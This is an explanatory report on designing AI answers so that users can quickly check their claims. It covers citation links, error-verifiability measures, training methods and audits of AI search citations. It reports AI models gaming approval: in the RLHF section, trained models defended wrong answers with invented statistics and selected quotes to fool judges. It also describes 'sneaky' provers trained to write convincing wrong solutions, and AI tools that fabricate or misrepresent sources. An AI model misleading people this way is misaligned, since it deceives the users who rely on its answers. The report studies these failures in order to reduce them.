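Staff are more likely to announce an early closing on the office's own page than on a map listing, so the office's page is the better place to check opening hours. If it also lists the office's services, the user can check the first two claims with one link.

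The third link could easily open in the wrong place. The agency's instructions may list proof of address under both "First licence" and "Renewal", and a link whose text fragment contains only those words would open at the first mention. The system has to include enough surrounding text in the fragment to match the right mention.

The last claim gets no link. It is the most likely to be wrong, but the error would only make the visit ten minutes longer. Checking it by reading reviews would take a minute and probably not settle the question. The answer should present the ten minutes as an estimate or leave it out. The link for proof of address should come directly after the sentence it supports, because at the end of the paragraph it would seem to support the ten minutes too.

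### When users can't easily open the source

A system may have access to articles that its users would have to pay for. Many of the researchers Fang and colleagues surveyed had trouble getting access to cited works, and most chatbot users probably have less access. A link that ends at a payment page wastes the user's time and doesn't help them check the answer, so the system should look for a free copy or display the relevant passage beside the answer. If it displays only the passage, the user can't read the rest of the article and has to trust the system not to have left out something important.

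When a page changes, a link's text fragment may no longer match anything, and the link then opens at the top of the page. Linking to a dated copy lets the user see what the system read. This works well for a quotation, whose wording shouldn't change, but badly for opening hours, because the user needs to know if they have changed.

Phone users can't hover over a citation to preview the source. Tapping a link takes them away from the answer, and they have to remember the claim while they look for the evidence. If the link's label includes the relevant words from the source, such as "Thursday 9 am–6 pm (office website)", they may not need to open it. If the licence answer has room for only one link, it should be this one, because it has the greatest net gain.

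Linking to a check is harder in spoken answers because the listener may not have a screen. Google Cloud requires voice assistants to have a companion app or display with a word-for-word record of the conversation and its sources. The assistant must also tell users that answers may include information from Google Maps and where to find the sources. If it tells them by voice, it must do so at the first such answer and at least every six months. Such an infrequent reminder gives users no reason to doubt any particular answer, and a driver can't safely read the record before arriving.

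An assistant on a phone could instead offer to call the office, since one call can check all three important claims. Based on the numbers in the table, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of the claims is wrong, so a call that exposed 95% of errors would save about 550 seconds, or nine minutes, on average. A three-minute call would be worth making, but not if the caller first had to wait ten minutes on hold.

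## Can models be trained to give answers whose errors are easy to catch?

In the licence example, software added links to an answer a model had already written. A developer could also train the model to write answers whose mistakes are easy to spot. Training improves a score, usually the share of answers that are right, but that score doesn't measure how well readers can pick out the wrong ones.

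### Scoring a justification

To measure error verifiability, Zhu and colleagues have raters judge each answer once on its own and once with the justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation that the model shows with it. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification was right. In each group, they work out how often the verdict with the justification is right, and then average the four shares:

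v = (v_RR + v_RW + v_WR + v_WW) / 4

The first letter shows whether the answer was right or wrong, and the second shows whether the verdict reached without the justification was right or wrong. Equal weights stop cases that readers can easily judge without a justification from dominating the score.

A reader who accepts every answer scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5, whether the model is right 60% or 99% of the time, because they judge all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly. The table compares this reader with AI raters that judged two models' answers to grade-school maths problems.

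| Answer | Verdict without justification | Reader who accepts everything | Raters of Tulu 3.1 8B (88% of answers right) | Raters of DeepSeek-V3 (96% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 100% | 89.8% | 95.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 0% | 76.8% | 26.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0% | 50.6% | 7.3% |
| Error verifiability | | 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.569 |

DeepSeek-V3's score is close to that of a reader who accepts every answer. When raters had correctly rejected one of its wrong answers, reading its justification led them to accept the answer about three times in four. The method may explain part of this, because raters could reason in writing before judging an answer alone, but not before judging it with the justification. The figures for wrong answers are also rough, since a model that gets 96% of 200 questions right makes only about eight errors.

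The raters were three small commercial models. To test whether they were a fair substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without seeing the model's reasoning and 80.9% of the time when they saw it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement between the students and the AI raters was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

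### What raised the score

Zhu and colleagues conclude that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, greatly improves accuracy but leaves error verifiability flat. But when they tested two small models on four sets of questions, error verifiability was higher after post-training than before it in all eight cases, by 0.05 to 0.13.

The worrying stage is preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. Raters caught a smaller share of errors after this stage in 14 of the 16 groups of wrong answers, with an average fall of about 4 percentage points. They also accepted right answers more often, by 6 or 7 points on average. Preference tuning therefore seems to have made raters more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent writing hides the cues that reveal errors. But accuracy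 also rose at this stage, so the remaining errors may have been on harder questions.

The same doubt applies to the finding that the most accurate models tend to have the least verifiable errors. A weaker rater is likely to miss the mistakes that a strong model still makes, however the model explains them. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception. It got 90% of the competition maths problems right and had the highest error verifiability (0.833) of the seven models tested on them, none of which is current.

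Zhu and colleagues then rewrote justifications without changing the answers. The table shows the range of changes in error verifiability across three small models. MMLU is a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Rewriting | Grade-school maths | Competition maths | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps, formal style or simpler wording | −0.080 to −0.015 | −0.017 to +0.030 | 0.000 to +0.043 | −0.014 to +0.026 |
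| Doubts found by comparing several answers | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | 0.000 to +0.036 | −0.069 to +0.007 |
| Notes from a fact-checking model | – | – | +0.045 to +0.086 | +0.026 to +0.069 |

Changing the style alone didn't reliably help. Rewriting only the model's least confident answers to sound unsure didn't reliably help either. Hedging every answer usually worked about as well, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong.

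The methods that worked added information to the justification. For maths, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out where they disagreed. This didn't work for quiz questions, where the attempts contain facts rather than calculations to compare. For those questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, checked each claim, and the rewritten justification included a note beside any claim the stronger model had marked as wrong or unverifiable.

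These gains are modest compared with the noise in the measure. Tulu 3.1 8B's score on grade-school maths is 0.839, 0.788 or 0.757 in different parts of the paper, probably because the samples differed. The fact-checker's notes also have limited practical use, because a company with a reliable fact-checker could correct the answer instead of adding a note. And a note is only another AI's verdict, so the reader still has nothing outside the system to check the claim against. Researchers could use the same formula to test source links by showing the link only in the second condition.

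Both methods rewrite finished answers. Zhu and colleagues leave training a model for error verifiability to future work, but other researchers have trained models for related goals.

### Rewarding answers with quotes

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers a question with a claim and a quote from a web page. The system sends the question to Google Search and passes the results to the model. It lets the model write only text from those pages inside quotation marks, so the quotes are always exact.

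The reward came from human ratings. Raters saw two answers at a time, each with its quote and the title of the page. They marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and whether it was supported (the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They then chose the better answer. The researchers used 33,242 such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They used its scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score higher, and to pick the best of many candidate answers.

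Having a reward model choose among many candidate answers helped more than reinforcement learning. On short factual questions, raters found 50% of answers both plausible and supported before reinforcement learning and 61% after it. When the reward model instead picked from 64 candidates written by the model from before reinforcement learning, this rose to 80%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected. On questions that needed an explanation, the best result was 67%. When the system declined to answer the lowest-scoring third of questions, the best results rose to about 90% on short factual questions and 80% on those needing an explanation.

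A reader can check a quote much faster than a web page, but GopherCite's raters and reward model judged the quote without the rest of the page, as a user would. A quote that misleads out of context could therefore still earn the full reward. GopherCite's answers were no more truthful on TruthfulQA, and Menick and colleagues acknowledge that the model can pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. They also didn't test whether readers caught more wrong answers. Products have since begun to offer exact quotation, which software can guarantee without special training. Choosing a quote that would expose a mistake is harder, and GopherCite's reward did little to encourage it.

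### Training against convincing mistakes

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write both right and wrong solutions to grade-school maths problems with known answers. This model, the prover, earned rewards for right solutions in its helpful role and for wrong ones in its sneaky role. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right.

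The training alternated between the two models. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from all the earlier rounds. They then trained the prover against that verifier. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average for its batch, the prover's reward was

- V′ if the score was above average and the solution suited the role
- −V′ if the score was above average and the solution didn't suit the role
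- −1 if the score was average or below.

Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to find out whether people benefited. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the untrained model's, although the trained model solved many more problems. When the researchers rewarded the model only for right answers, its solutions became long and eventually unintelligible, and contractors judged them less accurately.

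The sneaky solutions, however, became harder for people to judge. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it is unsurprising because each new verifier had learned to reject the cruder mistakes.

The reward never encourages the helpful prover to make its own mistakes obvious. A wrong solution with a score slightly above average loses a little, while one that looks bad loses a full point. Readers benefit instead because the verifier is trained on many convincing mistakes, so the prover has to write correct solutions in a form that is hard to reproduce in a wrong one.

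Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right.

Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can judge them. The translator keeps the solver's answers unchanged. With small, old models, the pair got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model trained in the older way got 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

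Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people. Such a test would be useful because the translator keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it also turns the 43% of answers that are wrong into tidy proofs. The reward penalises translations of wrong answers that convince the verifier, but in Kim and Lee's settings it penalises unconvincing ones even more, so it doesn't train the translator to expose the solver's mistake.

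### Labelling the evidence for each sentence

The solutions in prover-verifier games cite no sources, because a reader can check a maths solution by following its steps. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to cite sources more precisely. After each sentence of an answer, the model lists the source sentences that support it and labels each link as a quotation, a compression (a summary) or an inference.

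The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter model and trained it to copy 12,540 answers with citations that experts had verified. They followed this with reinforcement learning on another 5,256 examples, with the reward

R = α × R_sim + β × R_prov,

where α and β set the balance between the two parts. R_sim measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer. R_prov uses F1 to measure how closely the citations match the reference citations, so wrong and missing citations both lower it.

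GenProve's citations scored 51.2 out of 100, compared with 44.6 for the best of 14 other models. The comparison favors GenProve, which had trained on thousands of examples in the same format, while the others only had instructions in a prompt. Nearly all of the result came from copying those examples, because the score was already 50.5 before reinforcement learning. When the researchers rewarded only the citations, the score rose to 60.3 but the answers got worse, which resembles the legibility tax.

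The labels could help readers decide how long to spend checking each claim. Comparing a quotation with its source takes seconds, while checking an inference may take careful thought. But the models in the comparison were much worse at citing inferences than quotations, so the citations would be least reliable for the claims that are hardest to check.

People rated the quality of GenProve's answers and citations, but Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether the raters caught errors. The training may not help much with catching errors, because its reference answers are well supported. They teach the model to cite evidence for good answers, but not evidence that would reveal a bad one.

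### When approval is the reward

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward predicts what people will approve of. If people can't easily tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can earn more approval by becoming more convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report that this happened in two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The table gives the catch rates, calculated from the published share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

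| Task | Reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted human verdicts on this task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | Passing two easy tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models themselves barely improved at either task. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations from the passage. One judge accepted an invented figure with the comment "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The untrained model also made up evidence, but its evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Judges used the full three minutes with both models, which isn't long enough to read several thousand words carefully. Because the passage was so slow to check, the quality of the argument probably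 influenced judges more than it would have if they'd had a single highlighted sentence to check.

These results are now disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. After correcting the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims. They still accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The size of the effect in normal training is unknown, so the falls of 18 to 24 percentage points shouldn't be taken as typical.

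Separate evidence suggests that raters reward answers for looking well supported. In the *Search Arena* votes, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, so a reward model trained on such votes would probably favour both. Researchers with access to the cited papers were less impressed by extra citations. Developers who want to reward evidence should therefore make sure that raters can open it and have time to read it.

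### A reward for cheap checks

None of the rewards above measures what a cheap check is for, which is helping a reader reach the right verdict quickly. A more direct reward would come from showing people an answer with its check, recording whether they accept it and how long they take, and comparing their verdict with the truth. In seconds, the loss to minimise could be

t + L if the reader accepts a wrong answer
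t + A if the reader rejects a right answer
t otherwise,

where t is the time taken, L the loss from acting on an error and A the loss from a false alarm. The table applies this to the repair shop's address, with 3% of addresses wrong, L = 1,800 and A = 300. All the inputs are again invented.

| What comes with the address | Catch rate | False alarm rate | t | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 54.0 |
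| A "verified" badge | 0% | 0% | 2 | 56.0 |
| Map pin | 60% | 2% | 5 | 32.4 |
| Link that opens the contact page at the address | 90% | 2% | 12 | 23.2 |

If people voted on which answer they trust most, the badge might win, but it does worse here than no check at all because it takes time to read and catches no false claims. The contact page again does best.

Training a model this way requires planted errors because real ones are too rare. Reliably detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70% takes about 350 wrong answers for each version of the model. If 3% of answers are wrong, people would have to judge nearly 12,000 answers per version, but if half are wrong, about 700 are enough. The developer then has to reweight the results to match the real error rate. Otherwise, the training will suit readers who expect half of all answers to be wrong, and will allow too many false alarms.

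The simplest test is for the developer to change 12 Mill Street to 21 in a finished answer and see whether the link reveals the error. But when a model gets an address wrong on its own, it may also link to the wrong company's page, which shows the same wrong address. Simple swaps would therefore make checks look better than they are. A harder test, based on the sneaky role in prover-verifier games, would use a second model to look for wrong answers whose links seem to confirm them.

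Collecting enough human verdicts may be practical. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people needed 33 seconds per correct verdict with three paragraphs. At that rate, collecting as many verdicts as GopherCite had rated pairs would take roughly 300 hours. A long training run might need many more, which AI raters could supply. In the maths experiments, small verifiers were a useful substitute for people. But a substitute that agrees well with people at the start of training may not remain reliable. In the programming task, the easy tests matched human verdicts almost as well as a second person did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), yet Wen and colleagues found that training on those tests produced programs that fooled people more often. The developer should therefore keep testing new versions of the model on people.

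AI raters also can't show how long a check takes a person. A program could estimate that time from the number of clicks and the amount of text to read, using timings from human readers. Each rater should see only what a user would see, while someone with access to everything should judge whether the answer is true. GopherCite's raters did both jobs with only the quote and the page title.

The reward also has to keep the answer useful. A model rewarded only for answers that are easy to check could leave out useful claims that are hard to check, such as whether a shop repairs cellos, and state only the shop's address. The developer could avoid this by using Kim and Lee's division of labour, training one model to answer and another to choose the check, without letting the second change the answer.

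Finally, this training requires knowing which answers are true. That is why so much of this research uses maths problems. Company addresses, licences and opening hours might also be suitable, because official records and live pages could supply the true answers automatically. But if the same register supplies both the answers for training and the check for the user, an outdated entry counts as correct, and training would reward the model for sending people to it.

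## When does a cheap check mislead?

A quick check can mislead when the source is out of date. If an AI answer gives a wrong address that also appears in an outdated register entry, a user who looks up the right entry and reads it correctly will become more confident in the wrong address.

How much a passed check should reassure someone depends on its diagnostic power, d. If a claim has a chance p of being wrong, and right claims always pass, the chance that a claim is wrong even though it passed is

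p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d).

If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, passing a check that catches 90% of errors lowers that chance to 2.4%, but passing one that catches 5% lowers it only to 19.2%. The two checks may take the same few seconds and look equally convincing. A check misleads people when passing it reassures them more than the drop in the chance of error justifies.

### Links that don't support the claim

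Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* says the overviews are built to surface information "backed up by top web results". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by running 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. A language model split the resulting overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the text of the cited pages. Of these, 11.0% lacked support.

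| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Looser support | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 pm (a page gave this time for the 2025 ceremony) |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one page gave 2023) |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (a page explained that it would only loop around it) |
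| Nothing about the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

An unsupported claim can still be true. AXS, for example, may well sell Coachella tickets. The 11.0% figure is also probably too high, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Forecasts and other live information also changed before the researchers saved the cited pages, so some accurate claims looked wrong. On the other hand, claims with "looser support" count as supported, though the Oscars example shows how weak that support can be.

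A link that opens at the contradicting sentence would let a reader spot the Artemis error in seconds. Confirming that a fact is missing from the cited pages takes much longer, because the reader has to look through all of them, typically eight per overview. Missing facts were also the most frequent failure, about 2.6 times as common as contradictions.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) judged each citation separately in *Verified Misguidance* and found a higher failure rate. They asked ten AI search models 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums and analysed 761,495 citations. A language model judged that 30.6% misrepresented the cited page and 27.1% led to an unsuitable kind of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. According to the published breakdown, about 51% had at least one of these faults. Suitability depended on the type of publisher, so even an excellent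 blog post by a surgeon would count as unsuitable.

The two audits covered different systems and questions, and they also counted support differently. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery accepted a claim if any cited page supported it, while Seo and colleagues scored each link. Someone who opens only one link is closer to the situation Seo and colleagues measured.

Other links are invented and lead to no real page. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found every article within the first three results, but the AI tools sometimes fabricated links, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models produce references for computer science topics. The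 share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. Those models wrote references without looking them up, so the rates don't apply to AI search.

Software can remove most dead links before the user sees them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 5% to 18% of cited web addresses didn't open. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. When models could use a tool that tests links, the share that didn't open fell below 1%.

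That is a large improvement, but a dead link at least shows the user that something is wrong. If the model replaces it with a working page that covers the same general topic but doesn't support the claim, the user loses that signal. The system therefore also has to check that the cited passage supports the claim. If no page supports it, the system should reconsider the claim rather than keep looking for a link.

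### Checks that test the easy part

Suppose an assistant says that a clinic on Harbour Road takes new patients, and shows a map pin. As with the licence office, the pin confirms only that the place exists. If there is a 20% chance that the clinic has stopped taking patients, and the map would show this one time in twenty, a user who sees no problem on the map still has a 19.2% chance of a wasted call or visit.

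An exact passage can have the same weakness, as the Oscars claim shows. A reader who searches the cited page for "10:30" will find it in a sentence about when the Oscars end, and only the year is wrong. A link that highlighted just the time would make the mistake harder to notice than a link to the whole paragraph.

Judging a citation by its publisher's name is no substitute for checking whether the answer represents the page accurately. By the counts Seo and colleagues published, rejecting every unsuitable source would have removed about 22% of the citations that misrepresented a page and about 30% of those that didn't, leaving a larger share of misrepresentations among the rest. GPT-5 rarely cited unsuitable sources (8.0%) but often misrepresented the pages it cited (42.3%). A Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable sources more often (30.1%) but misrepresented pages less often (12.3%). Newer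 models have since replaced both.

The simplest remedy is to tell users what the check leaves out. The label on the pin could read "Shows the location only. Call to ask about new patients", with the clinic's number beside it. No experiment described here tested labels like this. General disclaimers had no significant effect in the German study of election searches, but a label about one specific gap gives the user more to act on. The assistant could also claim less by giving the clinic's address and saying it couldn't confirm whether the clinic takes new patients.

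### Sources that repeat the same mistake

People often feel safer when two websites agree. If each has a 60% chance of exposing an error and they are independent, both will miss it 16% of the time. If the second copied the first, both will miss it 40% of the time, but the user will still see two confirmations.

The Tow Center found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles, so three links can lead to the same reporter's work and the same mistakes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues also observed errors spreading from one academic paper to another, and 41.5% of the authors they surveyed admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. So finding a reference in somebody else's bibliography is a quick check, but it doesn't prove that the cited work exists.

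A source can also come from someone who benefits from a particular answer. Company websites supplied 21.1% of the citations that Seo and colleagues analysed. A repair shop's own page is the best place to check its opening hours, but it is poor evidence that the shop's repairs last. If an AI wrote the page, that AI may have relied on the same mistaken sources as the assistant, or on an earlier answer from the assistant itself.

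Asking the assistant whether it is sure is the least independent check, as the lawyer in *Mata* found out. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested more thorough questioning. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's initial answer was right for three of the four. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer themselves. They then questioned the AI, an old ChatGPT model, with suggestions from the researchers on how to cross-examine it, and estimated again.

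With the questioning, the estimated probability that people gave to the AI's initial answer rose from 53% to 81%. When that answer was wrong, the odds people gave it more than doubled on average (a rise of 0.80 in log-odds). When it was right, the odds rose by a factor of about four and a half. So the questioning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made them more confident in the wrong ones.

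When the AI's initial answer was wrong, people still reached the right answer in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%). In 20 of those 72, the AI had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced the right answer together from several replies, or did both. Overall, people were right 71% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every initial answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong.

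The remedy is to link to a record that someone else keeps for another purpose, such as a company register or the original court judgment. When several pages copy one another, the system can show only the original. This advice is based on the arithmetic above, since none of the experiments compared original records with copies. Even a company register is only partly independent, because each company supplies much of the information in its own entry.

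### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much better conditions for checking. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a short version of the task well, and gave each of them 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants

- estimated the probability of each of the two possible answers
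- read GPT-4's answer and estimated again
- researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose less in wrong answers than in right ones. Confidence in wrong answers also rose in a later wave of 39 people who earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

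Final accuracy was 74% for people without the list and 73% for people with it, no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. If everyone took the full 20 minutes, the group spent about 1,700 hours on research.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Suppose an answer about contract law makes five claims, stating four rules correctly and then applying them wrongly. A reader who checks one claim at random has a 20% chance of picking the false one. If answers like this have a 25% chance of containing one false claim, finding that one randomly chosen claim is correct should reduce that chance to 21%, and finding that four are correct should reduce it to about 6%. But if readers always check the rules because those are easy to look up, they can confirm all four without learning whether the answer applies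 them correctly.

The experiment is limited evidence about easy checks because participants got no links and had to find their own sources on subjects they didn't know. A link to the decisive sentence in a source might have helped them catch errors they missed in 20 minutes of searching. The questions were also hard, and current models are far more accurate than GPT-4 was then.

We also can't tell how much of the problem came from reading GPT-4's answer first. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right on average, and their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have held back the best researchers and helped the worst, but ten people are too few to show this.

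Showing evidence against the answer is the most promising remedy. In the earlier study, half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. They moved less towards its initial answer than the other participants and were more often right when that answer was wrong, according to an unplanned analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Their probability estimates were less accurate on the whole, because they placed less confidence in an AI that was usually right.

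A design based on this would show the best passage on each side only when the system has found a real conflict. Doing so for every answer would make users doubt thousands of correct addresses. The passages should come from real sources, not from the AI's own arguments.

### When a mark takes the place of a check

Google's Gemini app can compare an answer with search results and colour its statements accordingly. The Day After AI's *How Google’s Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations* explains that green means Google Search found content likely to be similar. A green statement comes with a link, but not necessarily to the source Gemini used. Orange means the search either found content likely to be different or found nothing relevant.

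A green highlight therefore doesn't mean a statement is true. A popular misconception should easily get one, because many pages repeat it. Orange covers two different results, so a correct statement about an obscure shop could get the same colour as a false one about a famous museum. Opening the linked page is a real check, but someone who takes green to mean "verified" has no reason to do it.

Peer review can mislead readers of scientific papers, who tend to assume that somebody has checked the references. In a survey by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. The researchers also examined 56,381 published papers from AI and computer security conferences and found 604 with invalid references. The share of affected papers rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Readers, reviewers and authors can each skip the check because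 they think another group has done it.

Merely offering a check may have the same effect, but the experiments on citations, including the one with random citations, gave little direct evidence that it does.

A mark should replace the user's check if it is reliable enough. In the repair shop example from the checking rule, 3% of addresses are wrong, and opening the contact page is worthwhile only if more than 0.74% are. A program could check the addresses and mark only those that pass. If it detects 80% of wrong addresses, about 0.6% of the marked ones will be wrong, and users are right to skip the contact page. If it detects only 20%, about 2.4% will be wrong, and users should still open the page, but they can't tell this from the mark because it looks the same in both cases.

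A developer who uses marks should therefore publish how often marked claims turn out to be wrong. That figure is missing for the green underlines in the storytelling tool. The mark should also show what the claim was checked against. For example, "Address matches the company register, 3 December" is more informative than "verified" and makes clear that the check didn't cover the opening hours.

### Checks that the answer is bound to pass

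A system that writes an answer and then looks for supporting pages will tend to find them. New Google documentation, quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), says that the model writes a response based on the search results, then links to pages that support it. Google chooses which of these links to display by weighing relevance, quality, layout and source diversity. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* also covers how the company checks that responses and links are accurate.

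Even an accurate link can be one-sided. Suppose the system finds two old directories that list the Harbour Road clinic as taking new patients, and a recent notice on the clinic's own website saying it has stopped. If the system relies on the directories, it will say the clinic is taking new patients and link to one of them. The link works, opens at the right passage and fully supports the claim. It would pass every test of links described so far, because those tests examine only the pages the system cites.

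This can happen without any intent to deceive, although training that rewards approval could make it worse. In the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4% of claims, so contrary evidence does sometimes reach the user. Finding out how often it doesn't would require comparing the cited pages with everything the system retrieved, which outsiders can't see.

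In the closest thing to an experiment on this question, half of the freelancers got a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research about its own answer. Subject experts thought only about 40% of these points were likely to help a non-expert. Freelancers with the list became just as confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as those without it, and less confident in its right answers. This was a mild test, because nobody had asked GPT-4 to choose points on which its answer would hold up.

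Designers can reduce this risk by choosing the kind of check before the model writes its answer. For example, they could require every claim about a company's registered address to link to the official register, so that the model couldn't substitute a page that supports its answer. For questions without an obvious official record, a second system could search for the strongest evidence against the answer, and the assistant could display any relevant, credible evidence it finds. The results from arguments on both sides give some reason to expect this to help, but these studies did not test a search for real contrary passages.

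### Who should do the checking?

Some people will object that easy checks let developers pass their own work on to users. A company could release an unreliable assistant, attach a link to every claim and blame users who didn't check the links.

This objection is serious because checking takes so much work. The overviews in the audit averaged about 13 claims, so spending 12 seconds on each would take more than two and a half minutes, far longer than most people want to spend on a search. If a million people each spend 12 seconds checking the same wrong claim, they spend over 3,300 hours finding an error that the developer could have corrected once. In the study by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, sixteen people took about a month to review 2,530 suspicious references by hand, and found that 739 were invalid.

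But some errors are hard for a developer to prevent. The clinic may have stopped taking patients an hour ago, or the user may have meant a different clinic with the same name. A user who can't check the answer is worse off in these cases, whoever is to blame.

Links also help outsiders hold developers responsible. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery could measure unsupported claims only because Google's overviews cite their sources, sometimes down to the passage. Without links, only Google could check how well its answers match their sources.

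A link also doesn't necessarily protect the developer in court. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, even though overviews come with links (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). This ruling doesn't settle the question for other countries or products.

The objection is strongest where the developer already has everything needed to find the error. In the audit, 2.7% of the claims contradicted a page that Google cited, and the researchers found those contradictions with an off-the-shelf language model. A developer can run the same comparison before showing the answer, so users shouldn't be the first to make it. It is more reasonable to leave users the checks that depend on what they meant, what has changed since, or how much an error would matter to them.
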